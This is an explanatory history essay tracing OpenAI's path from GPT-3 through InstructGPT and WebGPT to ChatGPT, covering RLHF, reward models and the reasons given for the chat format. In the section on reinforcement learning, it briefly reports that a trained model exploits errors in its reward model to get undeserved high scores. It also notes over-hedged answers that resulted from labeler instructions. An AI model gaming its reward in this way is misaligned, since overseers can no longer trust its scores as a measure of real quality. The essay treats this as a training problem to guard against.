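# How OpenAI moved from instruction-following models to ChatGPT, and why the chat format mattered

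## From GPT-3 to ChatGPT: the models, the people and the sources

ChatGPT is a program that answers typed messages in conversation. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on the web as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first mass-market chatbot. ChatGPT uses a language model, a statistical system that produces text one small piece at a time. OpenAI had offered access to such models since 2020, mainly to software developers.

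ChatGPT's popularity puzzled OpenAI's own staff. It reached a million users within five days, according to a tweet by OpenAI's president cited in a press account that Willison (2023) quotes. GPT-3, the model OpenAI first offered to developers, had taken about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups, according to figures from chief executive Sam Altman reproduced in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. Yet the people who built ChatGPT did not think they had made a much more capable model. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for MIT Technology Review three months after the launch, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what their users want, said "We don't know" about the reasons for its popularity, and noted that developers had had the same basic models for almost a year. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that standard benchmarks showed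 no substantial difference.

By this account, ChatGPT was hardly more capable than the models before it, but its format was new. OpenAI had trained it on conversations and put it on a free chat page. The way earlier models responded to typed questions helps show why that might matter.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It learns from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make the token that actually comes next more probable. For a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training maximises the sum, over every position t, of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). To produce new text, the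 program picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. Evan Morikawa, who led the engineers behind ChatGPT at OpenAI, explains this process in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work*.

That objective doesn't reward answering. The model treats the user's text, the prompt, as the beginning of a document and extends it. A copy of OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published in January 2022, shows an example in which staff gave GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable continuation, since a web page with one such request may well list others. GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage," Leike said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

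A developer who wanted the explanation had to change the prompt. For example, it could start with the request about gravity and an answer in two sentences that a child could understand, then give the request about the big bang and a similarly short answer, and end with the request about the moon landing. Because the earlier requests were each followed by an answer, the most probable continuation would be a simple account of people going to the moon.

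This technique, few-shot prompting, was the central result of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind, and the researchers gave it every task as text alone, without further training. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to customers through a new API, an interface that let outside developers send text to the models from their own programs. OpenAI (2020) described the API as "text in, text out". Developers could "program" it with a few examples, though how well this worked depended on how complex the task was.

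Getting the examples right took skill. Schulman told the podcast host Chauhan in the autumn of 2022 that prompting "is itself an art". He pictured a base model as an ensemble of all the people who have written on the internet. Given a prompt, it has to do something like work out who wrote it and continue in that style, so it would continue a post from a forum of stock-market gamblers differently from a *New York Times* article. A question by itself does little to narrow down the continuation, because on a web page it could be followed by a good answer, a joke or a riddle.

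The alternative was to change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of material so that it behaves as desired without worked examples in the prompt. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. An instruction-following model is a base model fine-tuned to do what a single written request asks. A chat model has learned from conversations and answers the latest message in light of the earlier ones.

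### The systems in order

| Date | System | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 in the API | A base model, open to approved developers |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | A research model that searched the web and wrote answers with citations |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | Instruction-following models built on GPT-3, which became the default in the API |
| Early 2022 (end of training) | GPT-3.5 | A newer series of models, trained on text and code |
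| August 2022 (end of training) | GPT-4 | A much stronger model, still unreleased when ChatGPT appeared |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A chat model built on GPT-3.5 |

OpenAI's announcements lagged behind its work on the models. InstructGPT had been in beta on the API for more than a year when OpenAI announced it. GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022, according to the ChatGPT launch post (OpenAI, 2022), but its name became public only when ChatGPT came out, as AIwire (2022) noted the following week. The month given for GPT-4 comes from Schulman's memory, in a May 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. In April 2023 he had already told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that GPT-4 was finished before ChatGPT's release, which means OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5 when it already had GPT-4.

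Conversation was also not new to OpenAI's customers. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, and OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) lists conversation among their features.

Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that it was fine-tuned from the same language model as InstructGPT, and Heaven's own text calls InstructGPT a version of GPT-3.5. Both claims conflict with OpenAI's posts, which describe the InstructGPT of January 2022 as coming from GPT-3. Fedus was probably thinking of later instruction-following models. Schulman told Patel about one that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning and released shortly before ChatGPT, and he thought that adding a chat wrapper would have brought it "decently close" to ChatGPT. ChatGPT differed from the original InstructGPT in having a newer base model as well as training on dialogue. Its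 reception is surprising because it added little beyond the dialogue training and the chat page to what developers could already use in the autumn of 2022.

### Who told the story, and when

Schulman gives the fullest account. He led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, and he gave interviews in October 2022, March 2023, April 2023 and May 2024, before leaving for Anthropic, a rival company. But his knowledge is uneven. He told Chauhan that he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT and had mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure and training details.

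Leike also spoke to reporters before and after ChatGPT's launch. He explained InstructGPT on the day of its release to Axios and to Kahn (2022), whose article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* appeared in a *Fortune* newsletter. Heaven published Leike's remarks about ChatGPT thirteen months later. Heaven also interviewed Fedus, who looked back again in December 2024 with Christina Kim, a researcher on both WebGPT and ChatGPT. Their recollections appeared in an anniversary article from The Verge that survives in TechYes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024).

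The other three spoke for the product and the company. Mira Murati, chief technology officer when ChatGPT came out, co-wrote the June 2020 API announcement. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT as a product, appears in the launch post's acknowledgments, but his recollections on OpenAI's podcast date from mid-2025. Altman gave his explanations for ChatGPT's success in interviews afterward.

Nearly everything these people have said about the reasons for chat is therefore recollection from after ChatGPT had succeeded, and most of them were describing their employer's product. Heaven and Manke also edited their interviews for length and clarity, and Patel thanks an editor for his transcript.

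Participants' emphasis can shift even within weeks. Schulman told Heaven in March 2023 that the people who tested ChatGPT before its release had "positive impressions", and Fedus said that the private test had given the team confidence. A month later, Schulman told Manke that the testers, perhaps 30 or 40 friends and family, basically liked it but that "no one really raved about it". The statements are compatible, but a historian with only one of them would form a quite different idea of how much OpenAI knew in advance.

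Modesty could also serve OpenAI's interests, because the claim that ChatGPT was no great advance supported the decision to release it under the safety standards it had used for earlier models. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that the staff had not thought of ChatGPT as "a completely new risk". The launch post, written before ChatGPT's success, supports the modest claim. In it, OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and reported using the same training methods, with "slight differences in the data collection setup". Schulman's remark about benchmarks is weaker evidence, because he gave no scores.

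Reports from the time also need checking. Axios reported that GPT-3, when asked about the moon landing, might explain gravity, relativity and the big bang, but the published output contains no explanations, only further requests. Kahn, who also got the example from Leike, described the output correctly.

What people wrote or said before 30 November 2022 deserves the most weight, and a motive that first appears in 2023 or later is best treated as plausible but unconfirmed. Agreement among the later accounts adds only limited support, because the witnesses were colleagues who could easily have settled on a common version.

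### An interview from before the launch

Schulman's conversation with Chauhan deserves particular attention for this reason. Chauhan released it as an episode of *TalkRL*, a podcast about reinforcement learning, on 18 October 2022, six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. They recorded it between September and mid-October, since Schulman mentions a recent paper on Sparrow, a dialogue system that the AI company DeepMind presented in September 2022, and a talk he has yet to give at a conference later that year.

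He doesn't mention developing a chat assistant in the podcast with Chauhan. He later told Patel that his team had by then spent most of the year on one, and that friends and family had been trying it for a while. His silence on the podcast is therefore not evidence that the project didn't exist or didn't matter to him. He had an obvious reason not to discuss an unreleased product in public, and Chauhan, who asked mostly about published papers, didn't ask about one.

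In the 2022 interview, Chauhan asked where the idea for WebGPT had come from. Schulman answered at length, describing an abandoned early project on controlling web browsers and GPT-3's trouble with factual accuracy. He said the aims were to find out whether a language model could carry out a process of many steps and to make its answers more truthful. In 2024 he told Patel that question answering "really wants to be in a chat" because people want to ask follow-up questions, and that after the first version of WebGPT it was clear the next should be conversational. He didn't make that argument in 2022, though the question invited it. He may well have held that view already, but as evidence of what moved the team at the time, his 2024 account relies on a memory more than two years old.

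Schulman also told Chauhan that his team had been working on a "contextual bandit" problem, a single-step task in which the model gives one response to a query and that response receives a reward. He said a conversation with a reward only at the very end would need a different method, probably one that estimates how much each message contributes to the result. He expected this to become relevant at some point, but had seen no case in his own field that required it. His single-step description could also describe work on a chat model. According to the launch post, OpenAI took single messages out of conversations and had people rank alternative versions of each, which would let a team train a chat model without scoring whole conversations.

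Schulman commented directly on chat only once, while explaining InstructGPT. He said that almost anything can be an instruction, such as continuing a chat, summarising a text, or suggesting names for a company that sells widgets. He treated conversation as one of many tasks for a model that follows instructions, and gave no sign that he thought the whole product should be a chat. The model that visitors to OpenAI's website could try that October was still InstructGPT, which they used through a big text box and a button that generated a completion.

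## InstructGPT and the limits of following instructions

InstructGPT could act on a plain request because OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further on examples and judgments from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this training.

### Why OpenAI built it

OpenAI wanted a model that people could use without the skilled prompting GPT-3 needed. Schulman told Chauhan that even good prompts didn't necessarily get the best performance out of a model. He described InstructGPT as a "small change" that would make the models much easier to use.

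OpenAI's alignment researchers also wanted to test a technique called RLHF. They defined alignment as getting an AI system to act as its users intend, including unspoken intentions such as not wanting to be misled. Researchers had developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then used it for single language tasks such as summarising. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the wide mix of requests that OpenAI's customers sent. They argued that work on real products quickly shows what fails, and that RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people. Murati later told the venture capital firm a16z that with instruction-following models, OpenAI's safety research became practical in the real world for the first time.

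These motives are better documented than most of the reasons people have given for ChatGPT, because OpenAI stated them at launch rather than after a success. In its January 2022 launch post, it mentioned both the carefully engineered prompts that GPT-3 needed and the first use of its alignment research in a product.

### What customers asked for

OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so it had labelers write the first ones. It hired about 40 of these contractors over the project, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They made up tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for uses that API applicants had described. OpenAI trained an early instruction-following model on this material and released it in beta in January 2021. It then collected the prompts customers typed into the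 Playground, its web page for trying models by hand, where it notified them that it might train on what they wrote.

The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and limited each customer to about 200 prompts. Over 96% of the material was in English. Labelers sorted the API prompts by use, as shown below. The researchers wrote the examples themselves, modelling them on real prompts.

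| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Supply the next line of a conversation |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade student |
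| Classification | 3.5% | Rate the sarcasm of a text from 1 to 10 |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of the story provided |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

A chat prompt was a kind of script. The user chose the model's character and sent the whole conversation as one piece of text. In one example, the user introduces Marv, a chatbot who answers reluctantly and sarcastically. The prompt contains two questions with Marv's answers, then a question about the first aeroplane flight, and ends where Marv's next answer should begin. InstructGPT had to write that answer, much as it would continue a story.

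The 8.4% share is a poor measure of how much people wanted to converse, because it comes from a page with a single text box that wasn't designed for exchanging messages. The researchers also excluded prompts from customers' finished applications, some of which offered conversation.

### Training on example answers

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labelers had written. Only 1,430 of the 12,725 training prompts for this stage came from customers. Labelers wrote the other 11,295, and the researchers often made several of these from one instruction by pairing it with different worked examples.

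Imitation has its own limits, which Leike explained in *Language and Human Alignment*, a Stanford CS25 lecture he gave after ChatGPT's release. When people are better than the model at a task, it is trained to copy something it can't do, and when it is better than they are, copying them makes it worse. He added that judging an answer is easier than writing one, so people can give useful feedback even on tasks they couldn't do themselves.

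### Training a reward model on comparisons

OpenAI next asked labelers to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The training set for this stage had 33,207 prompts, and about four-fifths of them came from customers. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise this quantity:

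loss(θ) = −(1 / C(K, 2)) · E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of parameters of the reward model.
- x is a prompt, y⁺ is the answer that the labeler ranked higher, and y⁻ is the answer that the labeler ranked lower.
- r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x.
- σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ) turns a difference d between two rewards into a probability, here the probability that a labeler prefers y⁺.
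- E is the average over the labelers' comparisons, and log is the natural logarithm.
- K is the number of answers in a ranking, and C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs they form. Four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Dividing by this number stops long rankings from outweighing short ones.

If the reward model scores the labeler's preferred answer one point higher than the other, it assigns a 73% probability to the labeler's choice, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores one point lower, the loss rises to 1.31. Training therefore raises the scores of preferred answers relative to the others. But if labelers split evenly between two answers, the loss is lowest when both get the same score.

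### Reinforcement learning against the reward model

In the last stage, OpenAI trained the model on about 31,000 customer prompts without any new human labels. The model wrote one answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO to make high-scoring answers more likely. Leike said OpenAI chose PPO because it had been invented there and worked pretty well.

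A high score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Schulman told Chauhan that a model trained this way exploits errors in the reward model, and eventually finds answers that get high scores by mistake. The researchers therefore penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. Training maximises:

objective(φ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

Here φ denotes the parameters of the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to prompt x. π₀(y | x) is the probability of the same answer under the supervised fine-tuned model, which stays fixed. The first average, E, is over customers' prompts and the answers the model in training writes to them. The reward r(x, y) comes from the reward model.

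The logarithm is zero if both models give an answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model makes the answer more probable than the starting model did. The number β, which the researchers set at 0.02, determines the size of the penalty. For an answer of 100 tokens, each twice as probable as under the starting model, the penalty would be 0.02 × 100 × log 2, or about 1.4 points of reward. An unusual answer needs enough extra reward to offset its penalty.

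The last term rewards the model for continuing to give a high probability to passages (z) from GPT-3's original training text, and γ, set at 27.8, controls the term's weight. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this decline an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any technique with a large one. The term removed most of the decline, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests.

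The whole procedure took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. OpenAI concluded that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts alone. This fits the staff's later view that ChatGPT was hardly more capable than the models before it.

But customers didn't use exactly the models in the paper. A footnote to the launch post says that OpenAI trained the API versions on the same human feedback but with a slightly different method. According to *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI hadn't used the paper's RLHF procedure for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, the InstructGPT models on the API. The paper's results are therefore only an approximate guide to the models developers used in 2022.

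### How much the training helped

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose requests had not been used in training. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put in front of every request, and the team used the best one they found. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

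They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Leike told his Stanford audience that this result "really blew my mind". The preference, found well before the model had a chat page, is good evidence that how a model responds can matter more to people than its size.

These preferences came from paid labelers, not from the customers who wrote the prompts. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had.

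InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising (21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3). But it could still accept an absurd premise. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. They also asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

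The researchers suspected that their own instructions had caused some of the excessive caution. They had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, so the labelers may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. Any confusion in OpenAI's instructions to labelers could affect the model in the same way.

### Was the task poorly defined?

Schulman thought such confusion was a basic weakness of instruction-following models. In May 2024 he told Patel that "complete this text, but in a nice or helpful way" was a poorly defined task that confused both the model and the labeler. With chat, he said, people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave.

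He said this 18 months after ChatGPT's release, about a project to which he had not been a core contributor. In the autumn of 2022 he had sounded more positive, telling Chauhan that the freedom to give any kind of instruction made the model very powerful. The two views are compatible, since a task that covers everything is also hard to explain to a labeler. But nothing in the earlier interview suggests he already saw this breadth as a flaw. The paper's account of the labelers' work is a better test of his diagnosis than his memory is.

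OpenAI asked labelers to work out what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Most prompts contained an explicit instruction, and Schulman's description is too harsh for these, since someone who asks for five ideas wants a list of five ideas. His description better fits "continuation style" prompts, where the user supplies the beginning of a text. Of the reward model's training prompts, 15.5% were in this style, and labelers marked 7.9% as ambiguous.

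One of the paper's sample prompts shows the difficulty: "Johnathan Silver goes to the market every day, and brings back a". A model could add "loaf of bread" and stop, or write a story about Johnathan's trips to the market. It could also ask what the user wants, because the line might be the start of a story or of an arithmetic problem that the user sent too early.

The labeling instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published support each of these answers. Labelers could assume that a user who sends the first line of a tale about a wise frog wants the rest, so a story about Johnathan seems right. They were also supposed to prefer answers that weren't overly long, which favors the loaf of bread. And if a request was too confusing, a helpful answer would ask for clarification. The researchers listed the prompt under "other", although they put the unfinished opening of an article about cover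 letters under "generation".

These instructions come from the final evaluation, where truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority. During training, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first. This difference wouldn't settle Johnathan's case, since none of the three answers is false or harmful. If labelers were evenly divided among them, the reward model would learn to score them about equally, and the model being trained would get little guidance on which to write.

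OpenAI told labelers to decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a "customer assistant" who was trying to help. This is close to the helpful robot that Schulman later credited to chat, so labelers of instructions already had a somewhat similar figure in mind. But it suits only some of the prompts. The user who wrote Marv's script wanted him to be rude, and a good customer assistant wouldn't be that rude.

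Despite these difficulties, labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had chosen at random between two answers. As a rough guide, this rate implies that each labeler had about an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer, assuming the chance was the same for every labeler and every pair. The separate group of labelers, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

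In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising, researchers who judged summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They were experts doing a single, familiar task, so if the variety of instructions had badly confused InstructGPT's labelers, the labelers should have agreed much less often than that. In an anonymous survey, all 19 labelers who responded also agreed that the instructions made their task clear, though about half the team didn't respond.

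Still, an average can hide problems with particular prompts. Most prompts had explicit instructions, and labelers could skip the least clear ones. Comparing finished answers is also easier than deciding what to write. Two labelers might both prefer a fluent story to a garbled one, yet write quite different stories themselves. Labelers who agree with each other may also misread the user, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged.

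Neither Leike nor Schulman described disagreement among labelers as a serious obstacle in general. Leike said in his lecture that labelers often disagreed, but that the model averaged over their judgments and inconsistency hadn't really been a problem in practice. Schulman told Chauhan that random noise worried him less than consistent biases, such as a preference for longer answers. He did complain that instruction manuals for labelers were becoming "pretty unwieldy" as researchers added rules for more and more situations. He was talking about WebGPT, where labelers compared answers to questions, and similar projects, so the difficulty of explaining a task to labelers wasn't limited to text completion.

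Schulman's diagnosis is therefore right about some prompts but too strong for the task as a whole. At most about 23% of the reward model's training prompts were labeled ambiguous or continuation-style, and many continuations are as clear as the tale of the frog. Schulman also thought highly of the instruction model that preceded ChatGPT, which is another reason not to treat the format as a fatal defect.

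Each of InstructGPT's training episodes ended after one answer, a limit that better instructions to labelers couldn't remove. A labeler might decide that the best response to the line about Johnathan was to ask what the user meant, and the reward model could learn to score that question highly. But the model never got to practise using the user's reply.

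## WebGPT and the need for follow-up questions

Before OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it had trained another model to send requests to a search engine, rather than a person, and use the replies. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to research a question in a text-only web browser and then write a paragraph-length answer with citations. Schulman, one of the project's four leaders, later described it as the start of the work that became ChatGPT, as did Murati.

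Schulman told Chauhan that the WebGPT project began as an attempt to raise GPT-3's accuracy on a well-known set of trivia questions by giving it web search. This worked fairly easily, so the team moved on to questions that need longer answers. When they later returned to trivia, GPT-3 answered 58.7% of the questions correctly on its own and 69.5% when it could read what WebGPT had written about them.

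### How WebGPT searched the web

At each step, a program gave the model a text description of the browser's state. In an example that Nakano and colleagues published, the description starts with a question about how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. It then shows a sentence quoted from a web page and a list of four past actions: searching, clicking on a page called "Gifts From Crows", quoting the sentence and returning to the search results. After that, it gives the text of the current page and the number of actions left (96). The model had to continue this text with one of the following commands.

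| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Click | Opens a link |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where certain words occur |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the page as a reference |
| Scroll up or down | Moves through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the written answer |
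| End: Nonsense or Controversial | Stops without answering |

After each command, the program wrote a new block with a summary of the earlier steps, which was the model's only record of them. Browsing stopped when the model ended it, ran out of actions or reached the limit on quoted text. If the model had saved at least one passage, the program then gave it the question and the saved passages to write its answer from.

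Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To stop the model from copying, the researchers removed Reddit and the question site Quora from the search results. They also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and the best of 64

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors demonstrated them. They researched questions in a version of the browser that had buttons, and the program recorded each action as a command for the model to imitate. The researchers collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each.

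They also collected 21,548 comparisons, in which a labeler read two answers to the same question and chose the better one. Schulman told Chauhan that labelers didn't necessarily know anything about the topics, which ranged from science and history to current events. The researchers therefore asked them to check whether a claim was supported by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, rather than whether it was true. WebGPT had to cite sources mainly so that labelers could do this, though citations also let users check an answer.

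Each comparison took about ten minutes. Labelers could mark individual claims and rate each answer's coherence and support, but the researchers trained only on the final verdict of better, worse or equal. Schulman called this "frustrating", because the other ratings took so much effort and hardly helped when the team tried to use them.

From the verdicts, the researchers trained a reward model like InstructGPT's, except that it scored an answer together with its references. They then used it in a simpler way than reinforcement learning. For a question q, the model researched and wrote n separate answers, a₁ to aₙ, and the program kept the one with the highest score:

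a* = argmax r(q, aᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Here r(q, aᵢ) is the reward model's score for answer aᵢ, and argmax selects the answer with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n or rejection sampling, uses more computation for each question instead of changing the model's parameters.

With n = 64, labelers preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, with labelers preferring its answers to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. These rates correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale. Combining the two methods added little further benefit.

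Nakano and colleagues offered several possible reasons. One is that the web is unpredictable, and making 64 attempts lets a model visit many more sites and then evaluate which search went well. Another is that reinforcement learning may have exploited more of the reward model's errors. Their main system was the largest GPT-3 model with best-of-64.

### How good the answers were

The researchers first compared WebGPT's answers with those of the human demonstrators who had taught it. On questions kept out of training, labelers preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. Imitation alone would be expected to reach about 50% at best, so the feedback from comparisons probably improved the answers. But the test was uneven, because WebGPT had 64 attempts at each question and the demonstrator had one.

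The researchers next compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on ELI5, a Reddit forum. Redditors seldom cite sources, so the researchers removed the citations from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new labelers and gave them only brief instructions, in case the detailed criteria didn't match what ordinary readers want. These labelers preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system's answers had been preferred 23% of the time, though that system used much less computing power. The 69% is less impressive than it looks, because many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers, and people ask there for original, simplified explanations, which WebGPT wasn't trained to write.

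The third test was TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It beat GPT-3 on both measures but did worse than people. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. GPT-3's answer, with a plain question-and-answer prompt, was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's was that you might cut yourself and people might be angry. But WebGPT sometimes quoted unreliable pages, which led it to answer that a wish can come true by the power of thought.

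The two models' scores on TruthfulQA aren't strictly comparable, because people judged WebGPT's answers while GPT-3's were scored automatically. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and empty answers counted as true but uninformative.

In all three tests, the model answered a question once and a judge assessed the result. The researchers never asked the model a follow-up question or tested whether it could recognise an unclear question. The people who had posted the Reddit questions did not get to judge whether WebGPT had understood them. A model could therefore do very well on these tests without being able to hold a useful conversation.

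### An ambiguous question and a pronoun

Schulman's 2024 argument for chat concerns these untested abilities. He told Patel that users want to ask follow-up questions, and that the model should sometimes ask a clarifying question because the user's question is ambiguous.

To study cultural bias, Nakano and colleagues asked the imitation-only model "What does a wedding look like?" 64 times. Twenty of the answers contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture (two on Croatian weddings, one on Indian and one on Vietnamese). Eight answers noted that there is no standard wedding. The reward model gave its highest score to an answer saying that there is no typical *American* wedding. Best-of-64 would have picked this answer, so choosing among many attempts would not have removed the assumption that the question was about American weddings.

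Suppose the person asking has an invitation to a wedding in Hanoi. The model has the relevant knowledge, since it usually described Vietnamese weddings when the researchers asked for one by name. But a web search can't reveal which country the user has in mind, so the obvious remedy is to ask.

WebGPT had no command for asking the user a question. It could only have written one in place of its answer, after saving a passage from a web page, and labelers would probably have marked it down for leaving the main question unanswered. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers told labelers to assume the most likely meaning of an ambiguous question. That rule is sensible for judging a single answer, but it doesn't reward a model for noticing the ambiguity.

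Even if WebGPT had generated a follow-up question, it couldn't have used the reply. If the user had answered "Vietnam", the program would have presented it to the model as a new question, with no record of the wedding. When the researchers prepared Reddit posts for training, they put "Explain:" before any title that wasn't phrased as a question. By that rule, the model would have received "Explain: Vietnam" and might have written a short history of the country.

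A follow-up question fails for the same reason. A user might ask what a Vietnamese wedding looks like, get an answer, and then type "How long does it usually last?" WebGPT would receive only those six words, an empty list of quotations and a full allowance of actions. Searching for them could bring up pages about colds or car batteries. A chat model receives the earlier question and answer along with the new message, so it can interpret "it" as the wedding. It can also connect "Vietnam" to the question it has just asked. Both of Schulman's reasons depend on giving the model the earlier turns.

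Conversation spares the user from restating everything, though the second question could be answered without it. The user could type "How long does a Vietnamese wedding usually last?", as people have learned to do with search engines. A developer could also paste the earlier exchange into the space for the question, much as OpenAI's customers wrote out chat scripts for GPT-3. A few of WebGPT's training questions came close to this, as they contained a Reddit question with another model's answer and asked for a fact-check.

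The case for clarifying questions is stronger, because a user who doesn't realise their question is ambiguous has no reason to rephrase it. A chat format lets a model ask such questions, but the model still has to learn when to ask them.

### Murati's case for dialogue

Murati's reasons overlap with Schulman's, but she emphasized safety more. She told a16z that WebGPT eventually turned into ChatGPT "because we thought the dialogue was really special". She said dialogue lets a person ask questions, correct the other party and express uncertainty, and that the company was very excited about it from a safety perspective. When her interviewer suggested that interaction lets people keep finding errors, she agreed and added that it can lead to "a deeper truth".

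Expressing uncertainty is the weakest of these reasons, because a model can do that in a single answer. With a prompt designed to make it more helpful, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the TruthfulQA questions. But correction needs at least one more turn, whether the user corrects the model or the model corrects the user.

WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions in a question, a weakness that correction might address. Nakano and colleagues chose 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, and wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. For example, they asked whether the moon landing could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. Affirming questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, though the experiment was too small to confirm this. In a conversation, the model could dispute the premise and the user could then ask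 for evidence, or the user could challenge a doubtful answer.

But people can only correct errors that they notice. Nakano and colleagues didn't directly measure how often WebGPT made things up on the Reddit questions, because labelers found it hard to spot subtle fabrications. They also worried that citations made the answers look more authoritative and that users would rely on them too much as a result. A user who trusts a false answer may well ask a follow-up question and be misled further. Dialogue is useful for safety research because it gives people a chance to correct a model, but it doesn't make them good at correcting it.

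The WebGPT paper offers little evidence that these arguments influenced the team in 2022. Nakano and colleagues proposed improving the system by training it on questions chosen to make it fail, and by having models find evidence both for and against a claim. Neither remedy involves conversation with a user. The earliest firm evidence is the ChatGPT launch post, in which OpenAI wrote that the dialogue format lets the model "answer followup questions, admit its mistakes" and challenge incorrect premises. OpenAI therefore included follow-up questions and correction among its reasons for using dialogue on the day of release, before anyone knew that ChatGPT would succeed.

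### Did WebGPT have a conversational interface?

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* gives a different version of this history, in which the team took inspiration from "WebGPT's conversational interface" and began plugging a similar one into GPT-3.5. If so, WebGPT was already a chatbot, and OpenAI only needed to put a better model behind it.

The system OpenAI published in December 2021 had no such interface. The model's input contained one question and no earlier messages, and each episode ended with one answer. In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI likewise described a model that receives an open-ended question and composes an answer. The model did see a list of its past actions, but these were searches and clicks, and the program started a new list for each question.

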